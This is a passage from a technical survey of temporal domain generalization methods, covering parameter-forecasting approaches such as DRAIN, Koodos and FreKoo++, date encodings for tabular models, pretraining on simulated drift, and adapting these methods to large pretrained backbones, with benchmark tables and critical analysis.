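The comparison between DRAIN and fine-tuning assumes Gaussian distributions, the same variance in every period's data, and a prior belief that the parameters do not change. DRAIN updates this belief after each transition, which reduces the variance on average. Fine-tuning does not learn how the parameters change, so it keeps the variance of the prior.

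The comparison with ERM is less convincing because it relies only on the fact that data pooled from two periods vary at least as much as data from one. More data normally make an estimate more certain. If two periods have n examples each, a common variance σ² and means that differ by d, the pooled mean has a variance of at most (σ² + d²/4)/(2n). This is lower than the single-period variance, σ²/n, whenever d is less than 2σ. A forecast with low variance can also be wrong, for example if it predicts that the boundary will keep turning and the boundary turns back.

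Another theorem in the paper ranks the methods' errors in the same order, with DRAIN lowest and ERM highest. The paper's experiments show that this ranking does not always hold. On a dataset of online news articles, DRAIN had an error of 38.3%, fine-tuning 34.0% and ERM 33.8%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's low drift. Low drift is a reason to expect no gain from a forecast, but DRAIN's error was 4.5 points higher than ERM's.

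### Koodos: continuous time

DRAIN moves in equal steps, while real data often arrive at irregular times. Koodos, the method of Cai, Bai and colleagues, describes the path by a differential equation. An encoder compresses the parameters θ into a code z, usually of 32 numbers, and the code follows a linear law:

dz/dt = Kz, so that z(s) = exp((s − t)K) z(t)

The matrix K plays the same role as the Koopman operator in TKNets, but it acts on encoded parameters instead of class features and can handle time gaps of any length. To predict at time s, Koodos takes the encoded parameters from the observed period nearest to s, evolves them to s and decodes the result into a classifier.

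Training adjusts the parameters of every period, the encoder, the decoder and K at once. For each pair of periods j ≤ i, the method carries θ_j forward to time t_i. Call the result θ_{j→i} and its code z_{j→i}. With L_i(θ) for the prediction loss on D_i, the objective is

α Σ_i L_i(θ_i) + α Σ_{j≤i} L_i(θ_{j→i})
+ β Σ_i ‖θ_i − Dec(Enc(θ_i))‖
+ γ Σ_{j≤i} ‖z_i − z_{j→i}‖ + β Σ_{j≤i} ‖θ_i − θ_{j→i}‖

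The first line requires both the fitted and the carried-forward classifiers to predict well. The second requires the decoder to recover the parameters from their code. The third requires forecast and fitted values to agree, which steers training towards one predictable path among the many equivalent ones.

On the rotating moons, the full method had an error of 2.8%. Removing the last of these terms raised the error to 30.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points over the five runs. This large spread suggests that some runs happened to find a usable path and others did not. Forecasting the parameters directly, without the compressed code, gave an error of 37.2%. On rotating digits, removing the last term raised the error by only half a point. One likely reason is that Koodos shares the image-processing layers across periods there and forecasts only the final layers, so fewer parameters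 can drift.

The eigenvalues of K determine how a long forecast behaves. Each eigenvalue λ contributes a term that changes as e^(λt), which grows if the real part of λ is positive, shrinks if it is negative and oscillates steadily if it is zero. On the moons, Koodos learned some eigenvalues with positive real parts, and when Cai, Bai and colleagues extended the forecast to 35 time units, its path left the expected spiral. They then set K = B − Bᵀ for a learned matrix B. This makes zᵀKz zero for every z, so the code z keeps a constant length and can only circulate. The forecast then remained stable for 85 time units. This stability came from knowing in advance that the moons rotate, and the same constraint would suit a steady trend badly.

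This analysis applies when K is a single matrix. For the digits and at least three of the other datasets, K was two layers with a nonlinearity, which has no eigenvalues in this sense. The paper's proof that continuous-time methods are never worse than discrete ones is also weak. It treats an error of order (s − t_T)³ as smaller than one of order s − t_T, which holds only for gaps shorter than one time unit, and the choice of unit is arbitrary.

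Koodos assumes that P(Y|X) changes smoothly, without jumps. Cai, Bai and colleagues state that other kinds of drift may need a different framework.

### FreKoo and FreKoo++: separating patterns from noise

Each period has limited data, so the fitted parameters differ from the best ones by some random error. A network that models the whole path will learn these errors along with the real change. FreKoo, from Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, separates the two with a Fourier transform, which rewrites each parameter's history as a sum of waves:

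1. Fit a classifier for each period and transform the sequence θ_1, …, θ_T.
2. Keep the frequencies with the largest average magnitude, up to a chosen share of the total. Transform them back to get θ_low, and call the rest θ_high.
3. Encode θ_low and forecast it with a linear operator K. Encode θ_high without forecasting it, and penalise its changes from one period to the next.
4. Decode the sum: θ_{T+1} = Dec(K Enc_low(θ_{T,low}) + Enc_high(θ_{T,high})).

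Training repeats these steps. The loss is the sum of the prediction error, the error in reconstructing the parameters, the error of K and the penalty on θ_high. Despite its name, θ_low contains the strongest frequencies, which are not necessarily the slowest.

The transform has few frequencies available when the history is short. Nine evenly spaced periods allow only a constant and four frequencies, the slowest of which completes one cycle in nine periods. Moons that rotate 18 degrees per period need 20 periods for a full turn, so none of these frequencies matches the motion. A steady trend fits no better, because the transform treats the history as one cycle of a repeating pattern.

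FreKoo++, which Yu and colleagues published in August 2026, learns the frequencies instead of taking them from a fixed grid. This also lets it use irregular times. It describes the encoded parameters as a sum of K modes, where K is now a number:

z(t) = Re Σ_k a_k e^(λ_k t), with λ_k = r_k + iω_k

The vector a_k is the mode's size and direction, r_k its rate of growth or decay, and ω_k the speed at which it oscillates. A trend has ω_k = 0. Each mode also gets a weight w_k between 0 and 1, which is high if the mode is slow and lasting and low if it is fast or dies away quickly. The thresholds are learned. For a future time s, the method moves the lasting part forward and freezes the rest at the last training time:

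θ(s) = Dec(Re Σ_k w_k a_k e^(λ_k s) + Re Σ_k (1 − w_k) a_k e^(λ_k t_T))

Training minimises the prediction loss, the reconstruction error and a fitting term, with penalties on growing modes and on large transient ones. The fitting term resembles a forecast in that it compares the code of period i with the lasting part at t_i plus the transient part at t_{i−1}. But the modes depend partly on D_i, so an analyst would still have to hold out whole periods from training to find out whether the modes can forecast unseen data.

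The weights can also be wrong for a real but rapid cycle. In daily data, a weekly pattern is fast compared with a yearly one, and FreKoo++ would freeze the weekly pattern if the learned threshold fell between the two frequencies.

**Errors at longer distances.** Yu and colleagues bound the error of the lasting part at a distance Δ beyond the last training period. In simplified form, with ρ ≥ 0 for the fastest growth rate among the true and learned modes, it is

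error ≤ (ε_a + B ε_λ Δ) e^(ρΔ)

where ε_a is the total error in the modes' sizes at the last training time, ε_λ the total error in their rates and speeds, and B a limit on their true size. If no mode grows, the exponential factor is 1 and the bound increases in proportion to the distance. For the turning boundary, suppose the model has learned a turn of 17 degrees per period instead of 18. It misclassifies 0.6% of inputs after one period and 8.3% after fifteen. With growth of 5% per period, an error in a mode's size would also double in about 14 periods. The frozen part adds an error that does not depend on distance. The bound presupposes that the same modes continue into the future, so it gives no protection against a change in the law itself.

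Yu and colleagues use 32 modes and codes of 32 numbers, which gives the modes 2,112 adjustable numbers: 2,048 for the sizes and directions, and 64 for the rates and speeds. The 35 training periods of the irregularly timed moons supply only 35 × 32 = 1,120 code values to fit, so many different curves could pass through all of them and diverge afterwards. The encoder makes the imbalance much larger, since its first layer alone has about 2.8 million weights. The combination of penalties and joint training selects a useful curve. Without the penalty on transient modes, the error on the moons rose from 1.3% to 6.7%.

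Fixing every r_k at zero raised it further, to 9.7%. This is surprising because the moons rotate at a constant speed, which steady oscillation should be enough to describe, and because a similar constraint kept Koodos stable. A plausible explanation is that the parameters do not follow the same simple path as the data, which is possible because different parameters can produce the same predictions.

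### Change along several measured quantities

Instead of relying on time alone, *Continuous Domain Generalization* gives each domain a list of measured quantities, z, such as temperature or income, and forecasts parameters from them. Its method, the neural Lie transport operator (NeuralLTO), moves the encoded parameters e from one domain's values z to another's values z′:

e(z′) = Π_k exp((z′_k − z_k) V_k(z)) e(z)

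A network produces the matrix V_k(z), which describes how the encoded parameters change as quantity k increases. When time is the only quantity and the matrix is constant, this is the Koodos formula.

In training, the method pairs each domain with its nearest neighbours and transfers its parameters to them. It penalises prediction errors and any mismatch between the transferred parameters and the neighbour's own. A learned gate reduces the influence of irrelevant quantities. For a new domain, the method starts from the training domain whose quantities have the most similar values. The method assumes that P(Y|X) changes smoothly with the quantities. The paper also requires that moving through an intermediate domain give the same result as moving directly, but the formula does not guarantee this because V_k depends on the starting point.

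The table gives error rates in percent, except for taxi traffic, where it gives the mean absolute error. The column "ERM with z" shows results for ordinary training with the quantities as extra inputs.

| Task and quantities | Training / test domains | ERM | ERM with z | NeuralLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons: size, rotation | 50 / 150 | 34.7 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| Digits: rotation, colour, occlusion | 50 / 50 | 31.8 | 31.7 | 9.5 |
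| Satellite images: climate of the country | 50 / 46 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Paper titles, by publisher | 40 / 43 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
| Yearbook: year | 28 / 12 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Taxi traffic: types of places in the district | 100 / 924 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 |

The gains are large where the researchers created the change and small on real data, except on Yearbook. Yearbook is also the only task in the table that tests forecasting. In others, such as the moons, digits and satellite tasks, the researchers picked training domains at random, so many test domains lie between training domains and the method interpolates more than it extrapolates.

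The error depends heavily on the number of training domains. On the moons, which have only two quantities, it took 20 domains to bring the error below 10% and more than 50 to bring it below 5%. Irrelevant quantities also raise the error. With five columns of random noise added, it exceeded 30% without the gate. On satellite images, removing the gate raised the error from 35.9% to 42.8%, well above ERM's.

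To use this method for next year, an analyst also needs next year's values of z. The local climate may be easy to forecast, but a district's future mix of shops and offices may be no easier to predict than the change in the model.

### The newest comparison with simple training

Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison is the most recent and the broadest. In its next-period tests, the periods are evenly spaced, and models are trained on all but the latest period and tested on that one. The table gives error rates in percent for the first five datasets and mean absolute errors for the last two. The number of periods, including the test period, is in brackets.

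| Dataset | ERM | Last-domain | Fine-tuning | GI | DRAIN | Koodos | FreKoo | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons (10) | 22.4 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rotating digits (5) | 18.6 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Popularity of online news (6) | 33.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 31.1 |
| Space shuttle status (8) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
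| Electricity demand (30) | 23.0 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | – | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| House prices (7) | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Energy use of appliances (9) | 10.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The longer-range tests use irregularly spaced times. The methods train on about the first 70% of the periods and predict all the rest, so the target can be up to 22 periods after the end of training. The Twitter task is to predict flu risk from tweets, and its measure is AUC, where higher is better. The measure for cyclone strength and house prices is again mean absolute error.

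| Dataset (training / test periods) | ERM | Last-domain | DRAIN | Koodos | NeuralLTO | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons (35 / 15) | 13.5 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Rotating digits (35 / 15) | 6.6 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Twitter (35 / 15) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Yearbook (28 / 12) | 8.6 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Cyclone strength (50 / 22) | 18.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
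| House prices (28 / 12) | 19.9 | 20.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

FreKoo++ beats ERM, last-domain training and fine-tuning on all thirteen tests, including the news data on which GI and DRAIN did worse than ERM. This is a much better record than the invariance methods achieved. Forecasting parameters can clearly work, and the methods have improved since 2021. The size of the advantage on a new problem is harder to predict.

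One reason is that the baselines are old. In the next-period table, the scores for ERM, last-domain and fine-tuning match those in Bai and colleagues' DRAIN paper to the last digit. Bai and colleagues had copied them, for every dataset except appliances, from Nasery and colleagues' 2021 paper. The ERM scores have stayed the same through five years of work on new methods, so a freshly tuned ERM might narrow the gap.

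The rotating datasets also suit the methods because, in both tables, they turn at a constant speed, and the methods assume a stable law of this kind. In the longer test, every test orientation has already occurred in training, so the model only has to continue a cycle. Last-domain training fails badly here because the data rotate far from the last domain's orientation. DRAIN also fails, but Bai and colleagues designed it to forecast one step ahead. Giving its recurrent network the actual time gaps reduced its error on the moons only from 53.2% to 46.2%.

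On real data the gains vary. Against the best simple baseline, FreKoo++ lowers the error by 2.7 points on news and by 0.4 on yearly house prices, where the older Koodos does better. On the longer house-price test, the error falls from 19.9 with ERM to 8.8, but CIDA, a domain adaptation method that takes the date into account, already reaches 10.2, so most of that gain does not require forecasting parameters. On electricity demand, FreKoo and FreKoo++ have less than half ERM's error. The 30 two-week periods cover only about 14 months, so the methods can hardly have learned a yearly cycle from seeing it repeat.

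Each next-period score also comes from a single future period. The standard deviations in the papers measure variation between random seeds, not between years. A method that predicts house prices well for 2019 might do badly for 2020, which could be checked by repeating the test at several cutoffs.

The ranking among the newest methods is even less certain. On Yearbook, whether NeuralLTO or FreKoo++ is better depends on who ran NeuralLTO. Yu and colleagues report an error of 6.1% for NeuralLTO, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and 5.4% for FreKoo++. *Continuous Domain Generalization* reports 4.8% for NeuralLTO, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Both papers describe the same split of 28 training and 12 test years and give identical scores for ERM, DRAIN and Koodos.

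## Giving the model the date and simulating future data

An analyst can keep the model's parameters fixed over time, rather than forecasting them, and either give the model the date of each example or train it on artificial data that resemble future data. Both approaches suit tabular data, where some of the strongest models are sets of decision trees, which have no smoothly varying parameters to forecast.

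### The raw date as a feature

The simplest option is to add the timestamp t as another column, so that f(x) becomes f(x, t). Predictions for later dates then depend on how the model treats values of t outside the training range.

A decision tree asks questions such as "is t above 4.5?". Its thresholds all lie between training dates, so every later date gets the same answers as the last training date t_T:

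f(x, t) = f(x, t_T) for all t > t_T

Summing many trees, as XGBoost does, doesn't change this. In the turning-boundary example, trees that have learned all five past boundaries use the fifth one, at 72 degrees, for every future period instead of continuing the rotation. Unlike a last-domain model, though, they can use data from all past periods to learn patterns that don't depend on the date.

A network with the common ReLU activation extrapolates in straight lines. For a fixed input x, its output is made up of straight segments in the date t, and beyond the last bend it follows a(x) + b(x)t. The training data may barely constrain the slope b(x), but far enough ahead the prediction depends almost entirely on it.

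In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) measured how giving tree methods the date affects their performance on eight synthetic and ten real datasets, most of them small. CatBoost and LightGBM are boosted-tree methods like XGBoost. The table gives AUC on later periods.

| Method | Training data | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | All periods, with date | 0.73 | 0.80 |
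| CatBoost | All periods, without date | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CatBoost | Last period only | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LightGBM | All periods, with date | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| LightGBM | All periods, without date | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| LightGBM | Last period only | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On the synthetic data, where the drift is strong, the date lets the trees favour recent patterns without discarding older examples, but it makes almost no difference on the real data.

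Networks did not benefit from the raw date either. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, added it to three networks and found an average change of −0.05%. Splitting the date into year, month, day, hour, minute and second made the results 0.39% worse. Such columns break up cycles. December and January are adjacent, but their month numbers, 12 and 1, are as far apart as possible.

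### Encoding time as cycles

Sines and cosines avoid this problem because they return to the same values after each cycle. For a cycle of length T, Cai and Ye encode the date as

Fourier(t, T) = [sin(2πkt/T), cos(2πkt/T)] for k = 1, …, K

They use yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles together, pass the numbers through a small learned layer, and can add the standardised date to represent a linear trend. The network receives the result along with the other features, so the date can affect how it uses those features as well as raise or lower all its predictions.

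Suppose t counts days, T is 7 and day 1 is a Tuesday. For k = 1, day 1 has the values (0.78, 0.62), and so does every other Tuesday, including day 8 and day 701. A model trained on a few weeks can therefore apply what it learned about Tuesdays to any future Tuesday. If the model uses these values linearly, it can only represent the weekly pattern as a single smooth wave with k = 1 alone. With a constant and the sine–cosine pairs for k = 1, 2 and 3, it can represent any seven daily values exactly.

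Now suppose a restaurant takes 30 minutes to cook an order on Saturdays, plus a quarter of a minute for every week that passes. Over the first eight weeks, the Saturday average is 31.1 minutes. In week 12 the true figure is 33, but a model with only the weekly encoding predicts about 31.1. Adding a linear trend gives 33. If the rise stops after week 8, the true figure stays at 32, and the model with the trend overestimates week 12 by a minute. The encoding extends a cycle into the future, but it provides no information about whether a trend will continue or whether the weekend rush will move to Fridays.

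The analyst also has to choose the cycle lengths. A weekly encoding cannot represent a two-week pay cycle because it gives both weeks the same values. Longer cycles require training data that cover a longer period. If the data run from January to June, the first yearly sine is positive throughout and turns negative in July, so the second half of the year lies outside the training range. One full year covers all the values, but it is not enough to determine whether prices were higher in December because of the season or a trend.

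Cai and Ye argue that networks lose this information unless they receive it explicitly. In a dataset of insurance quotes, the raw inputs varied with the day of the week and the time of year, but a plain network's learned features only separated weekdays from weekends. With the encoding, the learned features distinguished every day of the week. A network may also ignore a cycle because the cycle does not help predict the label, so accuracy on later data is the more important test.

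### TabReD and the ranking of tabular methods

That test needs data with dates, which most tabular benchmarks lack. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 commonly used datasets and found 53 that might change over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a split by time. They assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps and a median of 261 features, covering insurance sales, shop offers, loan defaults, house prices, restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, driving times and weather.

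To find out whether the type of split affects which method looks best, they tested four methods on three splits by time and three random splits of the same sizes. The methods were XGBoost; a plain network (MLP); MLP-PLR, which first encodes each numerical feature with learned sines and cosines; and TabR, which retrieves similar training examples and uses their labels. On six datasets, XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller with splits by time than with random splits. TabR also looked better with random splits, where it beat the MLP on two datasets and even XGBoost on the weather dataset.

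Rubachev and colleagues suggest that trees may exploit test-period examples that end up in the training set when the data is split randomly. Retrieval has a clearer weakness under concept shift, because the most similar past example may have an outdated label.

XGBoost remained a strong choice, with an average rank of 2.9 on the standard splits by time, compared with 3.8 for MLP-PLR, 5.0 for the plain network and 6.0 for TabR. Only an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks ranked better, at 2.4. CORAL, with the training data divided into nine blocks of time, did not improve on the plain network, and neither did retraining a network's last layer on the newest 20% of the training data. This agrees with the Wild-Time results.

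### Separating the training protocol from the date

Cai and Ye used TabReD to study both the training protocol and the date encoding, and the protocol had the larger effect. TabReD's standard split trains on the oldest data, validates on the next block and tests on the newest, so the data just before the test period is used to choose the model but not to train it. Cai and Ye instead trained on the data closest to the test period and validated on the oldest, which improved scores by an average of 2.18% across eleven methods. A random split into training and validation data gave almost the same gain, 2.17%, because it also puts recent examples into training.

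Controlled comparisons on three networks support this explanation. Moving the training data closer to the test period improved scores by 1.62%, and making the training-validation gap more like the training-test gap improved them by 0.59%. Validating on earlier data instead of later data lowered them by 0.91%. Validating on the past assumes that data changes about equally fast forward and backward in time, and it can't show whether a trend will continue. The comparisons did not include retraining on the latest block after validating on it.

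The gains were also uneven across datasets. For XGBoost, the AUC on shop offers rose from 0.576 to 0.620, and the error on house prices fell from 0.248 to 0.226. These two datasets account for almost all of XGBoost's average improvement and about 95% of the improvement for ModernNCA, a retrieval method. Cai and Ye identify the same two datasets as the most unevenly sampled over time. On grocery deliveries, XGBoost became slightly worse.

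The table shows the average change in score under the new protocol for each way of adding the date, relative to the same network without a date.

| Form of the date | MLP | MLP-PLR | ModernNCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.04% | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute, second | −0.70% | −0.15% | −0.32% | −0.39% |
| Learned frequencies (PLR) | +0.70% | +0.01% | +0.02% | +0.25% |
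| Fixed cycles and optional trend | +1.31% | +0.01% | +0.30% | +0.54% |

The fixed cycles did best, but their average gain was a quarter of the gain from the protocol and came mainly from the plain network. The two stronger networks gained little. About three quarters of the plain network's improvement came from house prices, where its error fell from 0.264 to 0.243, with standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.015 across random seeds.

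### Adjusting features whose meaning changes

If the date is simply concatenated with the other features, the network must learn how each feature's meaning changes over time. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) builds an adjustment for these changes into the model. Suppose incomes average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000 in an early year, and 60,000 with a standard deviation of 15,000 in a later one. An income of 50,000 is then one standard deviation above average in the early year and two thirds of a standard deviation below average in the later year. If default depends on relative income, standardising income by each year's mean and standard deviation keeps its relation to default the same, even though the relation between raw income and default changes.

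The method adjusts each feature x_i according to the encoded date ψ(t):

x̃_i = γ_i(ψ(t)) · YJ(x_i; λ_i(ψ(t))) + β_i(ψ(t))

A small network produces the scale γ, the offset β and the shape parameter λ. YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation, which is ((x + 1)^λ − 1)/λ for x ≥ 0 and has a matching formula for negative values. Setting λ = 1 leaves x unchanged, and lowering λ compresses large positive numbers, which reduces skewness. In the income example, β = −4 standardises both years when γ is 1/10,000 for the early year and 1/15,000 for the later one.

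Training chooses these parameters to reduce the prediction loss, so the method can leave a feature unstandardised if its absolute value matters. For example, a borrower's ability to pay a fixed instalment may depend on income in currency units. But the adjustment for a future year depends only on the date, so if inflation suddenly stops, the model will still apply the adjustment it extrapolated.

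Adjusting features one at a time also limits what the method can correct. It can rotate a straight boundary, because changing γ_1 and γ_2 changes the direction of the line γ_1x_1 + γ_2x_2 = 0, but it cannot undo the rotation of the two moon-shaped groups, which requires mixing the two coordinates. The method can undo this rotation if it also modulates the network's hidden features, because those features already combine the inputs.

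The table gives average ranks on TabReD among 20 combinations of model and date treatment, where lower is better. TabM is an efficient ensemble of MLPs.

| Network | No date | Date as extra input | Modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 16.0 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| MLP-PLR | 10.9 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| TabM | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Modulated TabM has the best rank, ahead of CatBoost at 4.4, although CatBoost received no date. Modulated TabM scored better than CatBoost on five datasets, tied on one and did worse on loan defaults and weather. Many of the differences are tiny. On driving times, for instance, both had an error of 0.161.

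For the plain network, modulation improved the average score by 2.09%. Adjusting only the raw inputs improved it by 1.83%, and adjusting only the hidden features improved it by 0.26%. House prices again accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. MLP-PLR and TabM applied modulation only to the raw inputs, because turning a number into sines and cosines destroys the mean, spread and skewness that the method is meant to adjust.

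The plain network was also a weak starting point, because Cai and Ye removed the special encodings of numerical features to compare methods on equal terms. On loan defaults, where ordinary preprocessing mattered far more than the date, the network's AUC was 0.55 without these encodings, and modulation raised it only to 0.553. The plain network of Rubachev and colleagues had scored 0.85 on the same task under the older protocol.

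### Pretraining on simulated drift

A date encoding helps only if the model learns how to use it, and a single dataset may contain just a few periods to learn from. Helli and colleagues therefore pretrained a network on about 31 million artificial datasets in which relations change over time. They built on TabPFN, a transformer that takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass, without updating its parameters. Each artificial dataset is made as follows:

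1. Draw a random causal network, in which each variable is a function of a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.
2. Draw a second random network that takes the date as input and outputs changes in the first network's weights.
3. Choose a small subset of the causal relations to change over time.
4. For each period, compute the new weights and generate examples.
5. Pick some variables as features and one as the label, then train the transformer to predict labels in later periods from the earlier ones.

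Covariate, label and concept shift can all arise, depending on which relations change. For example, changing how one feature produces another alters P(X), while changing how a feature produces the label alters P(Y|X).

With enough training, the transformer approximates a Bayesian prediction:

p(y | x, t, D) = Σ_m p(y | x, t, m) p(m | D), where p(m | D) ∝ p(D | m) p(m)

Here m is a complete simulated process, including its drift, and p(m) is how often the simulator produces it. In the turning example, suppose that 80% of the simulated processes that fit the five past periods keep turning and 20% turn back. Where the two futures disagree about an input's label, the model gives 80% probability to the label that follows from further turning. These probabilities come from the simulator, so they are the same whichever future is real. A process that the simulator never produces has p(m) = 0, so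 no amount of data can give it any weight.

The simulator's main restrictions are that few relations change and that these changes depend only on the date. If a real change follows the economy, the model can represent it only as a function of time. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not reflect the way many real datasets change and may miss some of the complexity.

The results fit this limitation. On the eight synthetic datasets, which include rotating moons and a sliding circle, the model reached an AUC of 0.844 on later periods, compared with 0.749 for the best baseline, and an accuracy of 75.4%, compared with 66.5%. The gains were smaller on the ten real datasets, where AUC was 0.822 compared with 0.820, and accuracy 73.6% compared with 71.2%. The model's probabilities were also more reliable on real data, with an average calibration error of 0.062 compared with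 0.083. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to weaker drift in the real data and partly to changes that are harder to extrapolate.

Removing the sine encoding of the date left AUC over all 18 datasets at 0.832, so the benefit comes from the simulated drifts. On the standard rotating-moons test, the model's error was 2.0%, lower than that of DRAIN and gradient interpolation but higher than that of the later parameter-forecasting methods. The computation needed for the transformer's attention grows with the square of the number of rows, so the larger datasets had to be cut to small samples.

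Pretraining on shifted data is not enough to teach a model to extrapolate. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also simulates related environments, but it mixes them without order or labels and draws the training and test rows from the same mixture. The model is therefore trained to learn from varied data rather than to predict a later period. Its high ranks on general tabular benchmarks do not show how well it handles temporal shift.

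### Generating the next period's data

*CODA* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) generates artificial data for the next period of the analyst's own dataset, whereas the simulated datasets used in pretraining are unrelated to it. Any model can then train on this data, including boosted trees, which cannot extrapolate from a date.

The researchers first tried to forecast the data directly with a recurrent network. On electricity data, a classifier trained on the network's output did worse than gradient interpolation and DRAIN. They had matched the distribution of each feature and the label separately, which ignores how the features vary together. Matching the full distribution on a grid would take too much computation, because a grid with ten values for each of eight features has 100 million cells.

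CODA forecasts a much smaller summary. It computes the correlation matrix C_t of the features in each period and trains a recurrent network to predict Ĉ_{T+1}. A generative model then learns to produce data that resemble the last period D_T but have the forecast correlations:

loss = reconstruction and regularisation loss on D_T + λ ‖C_generated − Ĉ_{T+1}‖₁

Chang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that if two distributions are close, their correlation matrices are close too. But CODA relies on the converse, that data with the right correlations have nearly the right distribution, and this is false in general.

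Correlations don't depend on the average or scale of each feature, so the matrix stays the same if every applicant's income doubles. Like anything else computed from the inputs alone, they also can't show a pure concept shift. In the turning example, the forecast matrix therefore contains no information that would lead the generator to move the boundary from its last position.

Including the label in the matrix would help in this case. With labels of +1 and −1, the label's correlations with the two input coordinates are 0.90 cos θ and 0.90 sin θ, where θ is the angle of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Forecasting these correlations would give the next θ. But correlations measure only linear relations between pairs of variables. Suppose the label is +1 when two independent, symmetric features have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Its correlation with each feature is zero, and stays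 zero if every label reverses. The reversal changes P(Y|X) for every input but leaves the correlation matrix unchanged, even with the label included.

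## Making the methods work with large pretrained models

DRAIN and Koodos can forecast every parameter of the networks they are applied to because those networks are small. For example, the network usually used for Yearbook has about 29,000 parameters. Practitioners now often adapt a pretrained backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset, to their own task. Backbones have millions or billions of parameters, and a network that forecasts all of them has to be far larger.

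In the version of Koodos tested in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, the first layer of the encoder connects every forecast parameter to 1,024 hidden units, so the layer grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, this layer would need about 68 billion weights, and the last layer of the decoder would need as many again.

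Gradient interpolation (GI) has no such encoder, but its extrapolation loss takes a lot of memory to compute. Xie, Li and colleagues found in *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift* (2023) that GI needed more than 80 gigabytes on satellite images, even though the image network, DenseNet-121, has only about 7 million parameters.

### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters that training changes. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W_pre fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

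W = W_pre + BA

If W_pre has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while its adapter with r = 8 has only 12,288. However, the update BA can then change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

Adapters alone don't make parameter forecasting practical for large models. With adapters on 18 of DistilBERT's matrices and small input and output layers, 225,026 parameters remain to be forecast. Koodos needs 466 million trainable parameters to forecast them, nearly all in the two layers that read and write the adapter. For Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, those two layers would need about 9.7 billion weights, more than the backbone has. In the experiments in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo all ran out of memory on every backbone larger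 than 86 million parameters.

Adapters also have the ambiguity that makes network parameters hard to forecast. For any invertible matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so two adapters with very different entries can produce the same update. If an analyst fits a separate adapter to each period, its entries can jump from one period to the next while the model hardly changes.

### Forecasting feature statistics or a classifier

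Xie and colleagues' own method, EvoS, forecasts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature that the backbone produces. With DistilBERT's 768 features, that is 1,536 numbers per period. The model then standardises the features f of each example before classifying it:

z = (f − μ̂_t) / σ̂_t

EvoS uses a single classifier for all periods. An attention module learns how much weight to give each earlier period and makes the forecasts from windows of one, two and three periods. Another term in the training loss penalises differences in the encoder's features between periods. EvoS processes the periods in order and stores only their statistics, so it suits an organisation that cannot keep old data.

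Standardising corrects a change in the level or spread of a feature, but it can't follow the turning boundary. In that example the inputs have the same distribution in every period, so the feature statistics from a fixed encoder don't change either. Standardising can also remove useful information, as alignment did in the flu example. The average of a symptom feature rises in winter because more patients have flu, and standardising removes that rise.

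EvoS was only slightly more accurate than incremental fine-tuning, by 0.8 points on Yearbook, 0.7 on satellite images (FMoW), 0.4 on HuffPost headlines and 0.7 on arXiv titles. When EvoS used only windows of one period, its accuracy on Yearbook fell from 95.5% to 94.1%, below the 94.7% of fine-tuning.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Diffusion for Future*, forecast the final classifier instead. Their method, W-Diff, uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Here the data are classifier weights:

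1. Train the encoder and classifier on each period in turn, storing the classifiers of up to eight past periods. A consistency loss trains the encoder so that old and new classifiers make similar predictions from its features.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate the difference between a stored classifier and the current one, given the stored classifier and the average features of each class in the current period.
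3. For a test period, estimate the average features of each class from the model's own predictions on the test inputs.
4. Generate 32 new classifiers from each stored one and average them all.

The third step requires unlabelled inputs from the test period, so W-Diff is partly a form of domain adaptation.

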